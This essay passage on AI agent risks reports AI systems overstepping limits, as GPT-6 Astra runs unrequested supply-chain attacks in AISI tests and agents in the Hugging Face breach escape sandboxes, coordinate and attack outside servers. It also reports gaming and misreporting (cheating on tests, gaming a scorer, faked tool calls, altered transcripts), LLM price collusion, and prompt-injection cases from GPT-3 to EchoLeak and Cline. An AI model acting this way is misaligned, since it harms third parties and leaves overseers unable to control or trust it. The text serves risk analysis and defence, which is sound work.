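Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran that experiment with two simulated firms. A separate agent set prices for each firm. Both agents used GPT-4, the model that had done best in an earlier test without competitors. In each of 300 periods, each agent set a price, then received both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The model had no memory between decisions, so each agent's prompt included results from the last 100 periods and the notes it had written for itself.

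The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit. They didn't suggest collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

Customers in this market prefer lower prices, but some stay with the more expensive seller, so a price cut wins fewer customers than in the textbook case. The study's demand formula gives these figures for a product that costs 1 to make.

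| Situation in one period | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers compete | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 33.7 |
| One seller makes the most profitable cut while the other stays at 1.92 | 1.66 | 41.2 for the one that cuts |

The condition for keeping prices high becomes δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.7) / (41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4. The numerator is the one-off gain from cutting prices, and the denominator is the difference between a seller's profit in the period it cuts and its profit in the price war that follows. Two sellers told to care about the long run should meet this condition easily.

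Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, neither of which would look like price-fixing to a lawyer. Both prompts led to prices and profits well above the competitive level. One repeated that the agent should protect profitability, and those agents earned close to the most that two sellers could earn together. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and it led to lower prices than the first.

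The agents' notes help explain the high prices. Among 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes caused high prices or only accompanied them, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They repeated this for three sentences, both agents, all 42 runs and 12 periods, or 3,024 combinations. Prices after the change were substantially higher. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods, much as the theory requires.

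The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a newer and much more capable model than GPT-4. They also held when the market had random noise, when demand for the two products was unequal, and when firms used different pricing algorithms. This last result makes it less likely that competition between AI suppliers would solve the problem.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a different form of collusion. Language-model agents sold several products and chose how much of each to supply, while the market set the prices. The agents divided the market between them, again without instructions to cooperate. An authority that compares rivals' prices for the same product could miss this, because each product may then have only one main seller.

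Earlier pricing programs could also collude, but there were good reasons to doubt this would matter in practice. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning, a simpler method, could learn to keep prices high in a simulated market of the same kind. But Q-learning agents needed long and costly training, and competitors could exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that firms can use language models without training them for each market, and can instruct them in ordinary words. An obstacle that seemed to justify waiting therefore disappeared within about four years. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have started using generative AI for pricing.

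Real markets differ from the simulation in ways that could weaken the result. New competitors can enter when prices are high, a manager may override the agent, and sellers may not see rivals' private discounts. With ten sellers instead of two, an agent would also have trouble telling who started a price cut and whom to follow. The results apply best to markets with a few large sellers and public prices that change often, such as air travel and online retail.

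### A simulated market of buyers and sellers

A careful buyer should never do worse with more options, because it can ignore the bad ones, and it should usually do better. If suitable offers are spread evenly between $8 and $12, then on average the first offer costs $10, the cheapest of three costs $9, and the cheapest of ten costs about $8.36. An agent can easily compare a hundred offers, so one might expect it to do much better than a busy person.

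*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents bought for customers and 300 sold for businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a certain dish and live music without knowing which restaurants offered both. The customer's agent could search, message businesses, receive offers and pay. The researchers ran each experiment five times, with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba.

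A customer's benefit was measured as the value of a suitable order minus its price, and an unsuitable order counted as worth nothing. A customer who pays $10 for a suitable meal worth $20 gains $10, but one who pays $10 for a meal that lacks a required feature loses $10. A buyer who pays too early can therefore end up worse off than one who buys nothing.

When the researchers gave the buying agents the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with an ordinary search. They also did worse when the search returned more businesses, although the theory predicts that a careful buyer would do better.

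| Buying agent's model | Fall in customers' total benefit when search results rose from 3 to 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its purchases. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. If real markets worked this way, businesses would focus on replying faster instead of improving their food or lowering their prices. Hammond and colleagues list this kind of selection pressure as a risk factor.

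Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from longer lists comes partly from the design of their experiment and the limits of the agents, and may not occur in agent markets generally. The experiment used invented businesses and customers, with no reviews, refunds or repeat customers to punish a bad seller. The models date from 2024 and 2025. A marketplace could remove much of the advantage of replying fast by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together. That rule would be easy to add now and harder to add once thousands of businesses have built agents around fast replies. Google, with more than 60 organisations, has already launched a payment protocol for agents.

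The researchers used the same market to test ways for sellers to manipulate buyers. Some sellers invented restaurant awards or customer reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most direct attacks put false system instructions in a business's description, telling every buying agent to choose that business. These tactics exploit an information asymmetry, since the buyer's agent can't taste the food or inspect the kitchen.

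Newer models resist the direct attacks much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so about 2 attacks in 1,000 would succeed instead of 38. But a seller can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98%. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to test it, so an attacker with unfamiliar methods might do better. Resistance to hidden instructions also doesn't help an agent recognise a fake award.

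### When checkers miss the same errors

Companies can add checkers to catch an agent's mistakes, and adding more helps greatly if the checkers fail independently. Suppose each of five checkers misses 10% of errors. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss the same error is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. If they share a model and always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as with one checker.

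Most real groups of checkers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each of the five checkers still misses 10% of errors overall, but some errors fool all five, and whether one checker misses any other error is independent of whether the others do.

| Share of each checker's misses that fool all five | Chance that an error gets past all five |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
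| 10% | about 1 in 100 |
| 50% | about 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

Even a small overlap in what the checkers miss removes most of the benefit. If a tenth of each checker's misses are shared, errors get through about a thousand times as often as they would if the misses were independent. Adding checkers barely helps, because they all miss the shared errors. Three checkers let through about 1 error in 93, and adding more could not bring the rate below 1 in 100.

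Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the dangers of networks of similar agents. Using models from different developers might reduce this risk, but experiments suggest that those models share some weaknesses. In Bansal and colleagues' market, every model, whichever company had developed it, favoured the first offer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether models cheated in its ability tests by completing tasks in ways the testers hadn't allowed. Every model it checked attempted to cheat, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked.

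These results show that different models can have the same flaw, but not how often they would miss the same error in the same document, which is the number needed for the table. A company can measure that by planting known errors in a few thousand documents, giving them to all its checkers, and counting the errors that every checker misses. This takes days or weeks, so the company has little reason to wait for an incident. If the overlap is large, a person or a conventional program may be a better fifth checker than another language model, even if the person or program misses more errors overall.

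### Unrequested attacks in a simulated security test

AISI has also tested whether an agent stays within its authorised scope when nobody stops it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave the model a security test in a simulation with no connection to live systems. Some simulated targets were out of scope, and AISI counted the runs in which the model still completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's programs depend on.

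| Model | Runs with a completed, unrequested attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A real supervisor who approves requests without reading them could have the same effect.

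Part of the increase may come from greater skill, because the table excludes attacks that a model attempts but lacks the skill to finish. Skill can't explain the whole increase, though, because Astra also carried out unrequested attack activity more often than the earlier models, according to AISI's summary of the test.

In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, by contrast, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings can be true, because an agent may behave better on ordinary programming work and worse in a security test, where attacking something is part of the job. A firm that uses Astra to write accounting software should probably give more weight to OpenAI's result, and one that uses it to look for security flaws should probably give more weight to AISI's.

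AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, separate programs that OpenAI uses to block harmful security work. The percentages therefore apply to the model without one of its main defences, and don't measure how often customers will see such attacks. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. It also warns that monitoring and isolation may become less reliable as models get better at escaping from closed environments.

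### How well laboratory results carry over

One clear success in an experiment shows that an agent can do something under the test conditions. How often agents tend to do it depends much more on their instructions, incentives and surroundings, so a rate measured in one setting may be very different in another.

A later AISI test shows how many conditions a demonstration of ability can depend on. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI asked agents to break into a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

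The test was easier in some ways than attacking a real company. No security staff were watching, one of Windows' protections was off, and an error in the network's setup gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. But the agents might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or help from a skilled person. Real networks also contain old, forgotten systems, which may be easier to attack than anything AISI built. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

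Another problem with tests of tendencies is that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation. AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra results. The bias could go in either direction. Developers train models to behave well under observation, which could make the results too reassuring. But a model that treats its surroundings as a game may do things it wouldn't do to real people.

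Making simulations more realistic reduces the chance that a model is responding to obvious signs of a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reports a test setup whose records the tested models couldn't reliably distinguish from records of real use. However, a realistic setting doesn't show that the chosen situation is common.

Even a correct signal that a test is a simulation may not safely excuse bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude was told during security tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet.

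### When a laboratory result should raise a risk's priority

A result should change priorities only if it would probably have been different for a safe system. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain failure will happen in its product within two years, and it can run either a contrived test or a realistic one. Both tests produce the failure 80% of the time if it is going to happen in the product. If it isn't, the contrived test still produces it 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the realistic one. By Bayes' rule, seeing the failure in the contrived test should raise the team's estimate from 10% to about 18%, while seeing it in the realistic test should raise it to about 47%.

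| Test | Chance of failure in use after the test finds it | Chance after the test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Contrived | 18% | 4% |
| Realistic | 47% | 2% |

The contrived test nearly doubles the initial estimate of 10%, which may justify an inexpensive second experiment. The realistic test raises the estimate from 10% to almost 50%, which may justify starting work on a defence. A test that produced the failure just as often in safe products would leave the estimate at 10%, even if the transcript looked alarming.

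Comparisons within an experiment help show which kind of test it is. GPT-5.5 completed no unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation, so the setting didn't force every model to attack. In the pricing study, changing the wording moved prices in the expected direction, and notes about price wars raised them. Those results support a particular cause. Checking whether the same cause exists in a real product is usually easier than guessing how often the failure would occur there.

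Collusion between pricing agents meets this test well. The cause is simple, the result appeared with several designs and a newer model, and companies have begun to use such agents. A defence may also take a long time to develop, because competition law often depends on finding an agreement between firms, and here there may be none. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, has said that "The model did it" is not compliance. Companies can start by recording their agents' prices and reasons while authorities work out how to tell collusion from ordinary price changes.

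The market simulation justifies a smaller response. Every model tested showed the bias towards first offers, but a newer model may not have it, and a marketplace can test its own agents in an afternoon. The arithmetic of correlated failure is a good reason to measure the overlap now, and the amount of further work should depend on the result.

Critics can fairly object that contrived settings make failures look more likely than they are. A researcher who wants to produce a failure can keep changing the setting until one appears, and publish only that version. Testers often remove the safeguards that would prevent the harm. After a July 2026 test reached real systems, AISI said that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. If funders responded to every such demonstration,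 the laboratories most inventive at producing failures would set everyone's priorities.

The objection is much weaker for attacks than for accidents. An unusual combination of instructions and web pages may never arise by chance, but a criminal who learns that it works can create it on purpose. Small tests can also miss accidents that matter. If an agent deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A company whose agents complete a million tasks a day would see about 100 such deletions in that time.

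Researchers can answer much of the objection by restoring the missing real-world conditions one at a time. They could add more sellers to the pricing market, or repeat the Astra test with OpenAI's classifiers switched on. If the attacks then stopped, they would next need to find out how often the classifiers fail, since the model's behaviour would depend on them.

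## What incidents in 2025 and 2026 showed about earlier priorities

Incidents on real systems show that failures can happen without a researcher arranging them, although several of the most serious cases of 2026 began as security tests. We can also use incidents to check earlier priorities. Prompt injection had a name almost three years before researchers reported it in a widely used office product. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 combined several failures that experts had described separately but mostly not ranked near the top of their priorities.

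### Prompt injection, from a prank to a working attack

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore its directions and output a silly phrase, and it did. The next day, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and warned that companies were already building products that put strangers' text into prompts. That week, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot based on GPT-3, and users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

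Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a box meant for a name. Programmers stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and Willison hoped that language models could one day receive instructions and outside text in the same way. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he admitted that he had no reliable defence. By April 2023 he thought this separation was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the way language models were designed. A company that chose this defence in 2022 would have put its early work into the wrong one.

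In early prompt injection attacks, users mostly typed the malicious instructions into a chatbot themselves. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could also plant instructions in a web page or email for someone else's model to read. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and applications they had built for the purpose. They warned that an assistant with access to email could leak its owner's data, that a model connected to other systems could let an intruder in, and that an injection could copy itself from one mailbox to the next. They expected more autonomous systems to make these risks worse. They also pointed out that the attack takes little skill or money, which gives criminals a reason to try it.

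The warning about email proved accurate in 2025. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's messages and documents. An attacker could send an email with instructions that later made Copilot send out private data, without the victim clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and its removal of suspicious links, then sent the data out through an approved Microsoft address. An attacker who studies layers of defence like these can look for a way through each in turn. Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it privately, Microsoft fixed it before the details became public, and nobody has found evidence that criminals used it.

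In February 2026 an attacker exploited a weakness at Cline, which makes a coding agent, before it was fixed. Cline used a bot based on Claude to sort the problem reports that users post on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown person reportedly used prompt injection against this bot as one step towards getting the credentials for publishing Cline's software. The injected instruction was in the title of a problem report. On 17 February an unauthorised version of Cline's software appeared that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, which may not mean 4,000 different machines. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and revoked the stolen credential the same day.

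Cline had also been warned about the specific flaw, but even a defence that can be put in place quickly doesn't help if nobody starts on it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) recounts that a researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw, got no response, and published his findings eight days before the attack. The attacker may have learned the method from his post.

### How common the attack is now

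Google searched monthly archives of the public web, each with two to three billion pages, for prompt injections, which are pieces of text written to give orders to AI systems. Most were pranks, business promotion, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files. These malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but they looked like individual experiments. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

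*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed about 15,300 prompt injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that human visitors don't see. In 5,200 controlled trials, smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and models followed them less often when also given the page's structure. An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would encounter an injection about once every 100 days and would usually ignore it.

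That calculation understates the risk for an agent with a credit card, because criminals don't place traps at random. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest that gives a better idea of what determined people can do. In it, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded, about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on several model families and on 21 of the 41 behaviours tested.

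There are signs that criminals have become interested in indirect prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Researchers also keep finding new ways to attack agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four teams that each broke agents in a different way within ten days in July. Their targets included a browser agent and an agent's stored memory.

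### What people did with the warning time

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection still has no cure. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, so there is no boundary between instructions and other text to enforce. Filters and training make attacks less likely to work, but they don't create that boundary. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from.

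David C recommends limiting what a confused model can do. Ordinary software should enforce the limits, and a model that reads a stranger's message should have no more privileges than the stranger. Under that rule, a bot that reads problem reports from anyone on the internet would have no way to reach the credentials for publishing software. He says that if the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

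Companies could have followed much of this advice from 2023, because it doesn't depend on knowing which attack will come or how the next model will work. Willison proposed a similar design in April of that year. David C counts a 2025 paper by researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH among the first major publications on preventing the attack through design. In the meantime, companies connected their models to mail, code and payments. SQL injection followed a similar course. It was first described in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and websites adopted safer defaults only after a decade of breaches. In 2023, the NCSC suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

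Nearly three years passed after the early warnings without a known attack on a major product. A firm that kept its assistant away from email for all that time would have given up a useful tool to avoid a harm that hadn't arrived. This is a reasonable argument against banning such assistants in 2023, but a weak one against restricting their permissions, which gives up less usefulness and would still help today. The early researchers ranked the failure about right. The mistake was probably that companies widened access while hoping for a cure, despite the high ranking.

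### The Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed virtual computer, and retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting one specified weakness. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

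The isolation failed because all the sandboxes used the same service for installing software. Agents that were stuck on their tasks noticed traces of other agents there and began to leave messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. The service also gave them a way to reach the internet. Someone who checked each sandbox separately could have missed the problem, because it was in the shared service.

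Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up, and instead looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them and started to divide the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

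METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, which is close to what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency. But agents also spoiled one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

On 11 July about 700 agents, most of those active, turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find clues about the scorer. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined quickly. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One held back for that reason until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

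The agents gained nothing in the test by attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. A forecaster who asked only what an agent would gain from the attack might therefore have ruled it out.

### The signs that came first

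The breach wasn't sharp in Ord's sense, because smaller incidents came before it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in the shared service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator access to the service |
| 4 and 5 July | Agent activity crashes the service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
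| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents set up a new board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. About six weeks passed between the first observation and the attack, but the people who dealt with the crash in July didn't know that a message board existed or what it meant. Economists' arguments for waiting assume that new information reaches the person who has to decide, but at OpenAI it reached a different team.

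OpenAI also runs software that reads its models' reasoning and flags misbehaviour. Before July, this software covered many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from the same incident.

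OpenAI seems to have understood roughly what kind of failure to fear but misjudged where it would happen first. It had saved its strongest safeguards for released products, which reach far more people than an internal test does. This overlooked the risk of running a very capable model with few safeguards on a task that focused it on breaking into things, though the choice seems sensible if one multiplies the number of users by the chance of failure for each. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public product made agents less likely to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

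The breach also supports keeping good logs, because investigators could reconstruct events from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But at least 20% of these agents showed an interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique and can't rule out that it missed better ones. Logs are therefore much more useful if agents can't write to them.

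### How reliable the accounts are

OpenAI chose the dates of the outside investigation, agreed on its questions, and could remove confidential material, though METR reports no important unexplained redactions. METR's researchers had six days on site and couldn't run the main model. They had far too much text to read, so they gave much of it to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to interpret the text charitably. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted as they did.

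A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. If investigators need a company's permission, they may learn most about the companies that are willing to be investigated.

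### Other agents that reached real systems

More than one company's agents have caused breaches like this. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests, after a setup error connected them to the real internet. AISI gave agents live internet access in 122 test runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

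AISI's figures are unusual because they include the number of runs. Ten out of 122 runs is about 8%, but with so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The runs were security tests, so they don't measure the rate for agents doing other work, such as booking flights.

Agents have also failed in simpler ways during ordinary work. One deleted a database at the company PocketOS, and Replit's coding agent had earlier deleted a different one. These failures can be explained without a theory of emergent agency, and tighter permissions or a separate backup would prevent most of the damage.

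### Where earlier lists had put these failures

| Failure | Earlier ranking | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First on OWASP's list, as a cause of goal hijack; in the lowest of three impact groups for Ghosh and colleagues | A working attack on Cline, and more attempts on the web |
| Deletion through excessive access | Likelihood 4 and impact 3 for Khoo and colleagues' coding agent | Deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS |
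| Unauthorised cooperation between agents | Described by Hammond and colleagues; insecure messages seventh and rogue agents tenth for OWASP | About 1,200 agents on one message board |
| Attacks by agents on outside systems | Part of "dangerous capabilities", among the top risks for Saeri and colleagues' panel | Breaches during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic |

The lists were better as inventories of failures than as rankings. OWASP's ranking looks right for prompt injection and too low for rogue agents, though its list is for companies that use agents, and most of them have never run anything like OpenAI's test. Saeri and colleagues' panel put multi-agent risks outside its top five. One panel member had called multi-agent systems a catalyst for other risks, which describes what happened in July well, since cooperation made the agents better at hacking. But the breach doesn't show that the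 panel's probabilities were too low, because the panel was estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and the known damage at Hugging Face was far short of one.

The incidents also showed a weakness in scoring rules that depend on published evidence. Before July, a cautious assessor would have rated it unlikely that isolated agents would set up a message board, because no case was public, even though OpenAI had seen one in May. Khoo and colleagues' preference for documented risks keeps speculation out of a register, but it can also exclude risks that a developer knows about and hasn't published.

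In hindsight, long lists of risks can seem more prescient than they were. Khoo and colleagues consider 48 risks for a single coding agent, and the MIT catalogue contains 1,725, so almost any incident will match some entry. Greshake and colleagues deserve more credit because they described a specific attack on a specific kind of product, and it later happened. Earlier work matches the Hugging Face breach less closely. Hammond and colleagues named the right risk factors, but a reader in early 2025 couldn't have used them to predict that agents would communicate through a service for installing software.

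### What incident records leave out

The number of recorded cases of a failure roughly equals the number of tasks, times the failure rate, times the chance that somebody notices the failure, times the chance that they report it. In this invented example, leaks are ten times as common as deletions.

| | Deleted files | Leaked data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a year | 10 million | 10 million |
| Failures | 200 | 2,000 |
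| Share that somebody notices | 90% | 5% |
| Share of those that somebody reports | 20% | 10% |
| Cases in the record | 36 | 10 |

A team that relied on the record would conclude that deletions were more than three times as common as leaks, which would overstate the ratio of deletions to leaks by a factor of over thirty. An error in this direction is predictable because a missing database stops work at once, while a leak may leave no trace visible to the victim.

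Real cases show how easily people can miss part of what happened. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system had attacked it but couldn't identify the model. If OpenAI hadn't linked its model to the attack, the incident might now be recorded as the work of unknown criminals. Scans of the public web are also incomplete, because they miss injections in private email, where the Copilot attack would have arrived.

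Incident records rarely include the number of tasks agents performed, and without it a trend in incidents can mislead. If incidents double from 20 to 40 in a year while tasks grow from 1 million to 4 million, agents have become half as likely to cause an incident on each task. The total harm has still doubled if the incidents are equally serious. A company deciding whether to trust an agent needs the rate, while a regulator may care more about the total.

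A record with no failures is also weak evidence. If an agent completes *n* tasks without a failure, a failure rate of up to about 3/*n* is still plausible, because an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of no failures in *n* tasks. For example, a company that has seen no leaks in 30,000 tasks can't rule out a rate of one leak per 10,000 tasks.

Some harms never become incidents. If pricing agents keep fares slightly too high for years, each price looks normal and no particular day stands out. The gradual loss of staff's ability to check an agent's work also happens without an incident. Economists or auditors could measure both harms, but someone would have to decide to look without an incident to prompt them.

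### How much one incident should change priorities

People who want incidents to guide priorities have a good statistical argument, because a team can learn more from one incident than from several quiet years. Suppose a team considers two rates equally likely for some kind of serious failure, about once every two years and about once every twenty. If the failure happens within a year, the chance that the higher rate is correct rises from 50% to about 89%. If it doesn't, that chance falls only to about 39%.

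The opposing argument is that some failure is likely in any given year. Suppose there are 50 possible independent failures, each with a known 2% chance of happening in a year. The chance that at least one happens is about 64%. The one that happens will fill the news and attract funding, although it was no more likely than the other 49 and will be no more likely next year.

Both calculations are correct, but they differ in whether the team already knew the rate. If it did, an incident is bad luck and shouldn't change the order of its list, whereas if the rate was a guess, the incident is valuable information. The attack on Cline should therefore have changed very little in the rankings of anyone who already had prompt injection at the top, though it was a good reason to check what their own bots could reach. The Hugging Face breach should have changed far more minds, because estimates of how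 readily agents would cooperate without permission rested mainly on theory and small experiments.

What a team learns from an incident also depends on how broadly it describes the cause. In early July, OpenAI treated the trouble with its shared service as an ordinary security problem. It blocked a known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Agents had a new board running the day the rebuilt service came into use. The repair addressed the specific failure, but the agents still had a shared place to write and tasks they couldn't finish. OpenAI now says future incidents may not resemble this one, and that it wants defences that also work against forms of misbehaviour it hasn't seen.

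## Capability thresholds that decide in advance when a risk gets attention

Developers of the most capable models use *capability thresholds* to try to avoid building defences only after an incident. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer promises to take stated measures. The promise applies whenever a model reaches that level, so the developer doesn't have to guess the date.

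### How a threshold works

A developer names a risk, such as cyberattacks, and chooses a test for it, such as breaking into practice networks. It then sets a level on that test and promises to take certain measures for any model that reaches it. For example, it might promise that a model able to break into a well-defended network unaided won't be released until monitoring software is in place to detect misuse.

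If the defensive software takes six months to build and nobody starts until a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to hold the model back for six months. This delays the product, but the public is much better off than if the model were released before the defence was ready. Holding the model back works only while the developer controls it and is willing to wait. It doesn't help against a rival's model, or against harm a model does during training or testing.

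### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI makes an ability a Tracked Category if the risk it poses meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal path from the ability to severe harm |
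| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible scenario ends in severe harm |
| Net new | People couldn't do the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right |

Three abilities meet them: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself.

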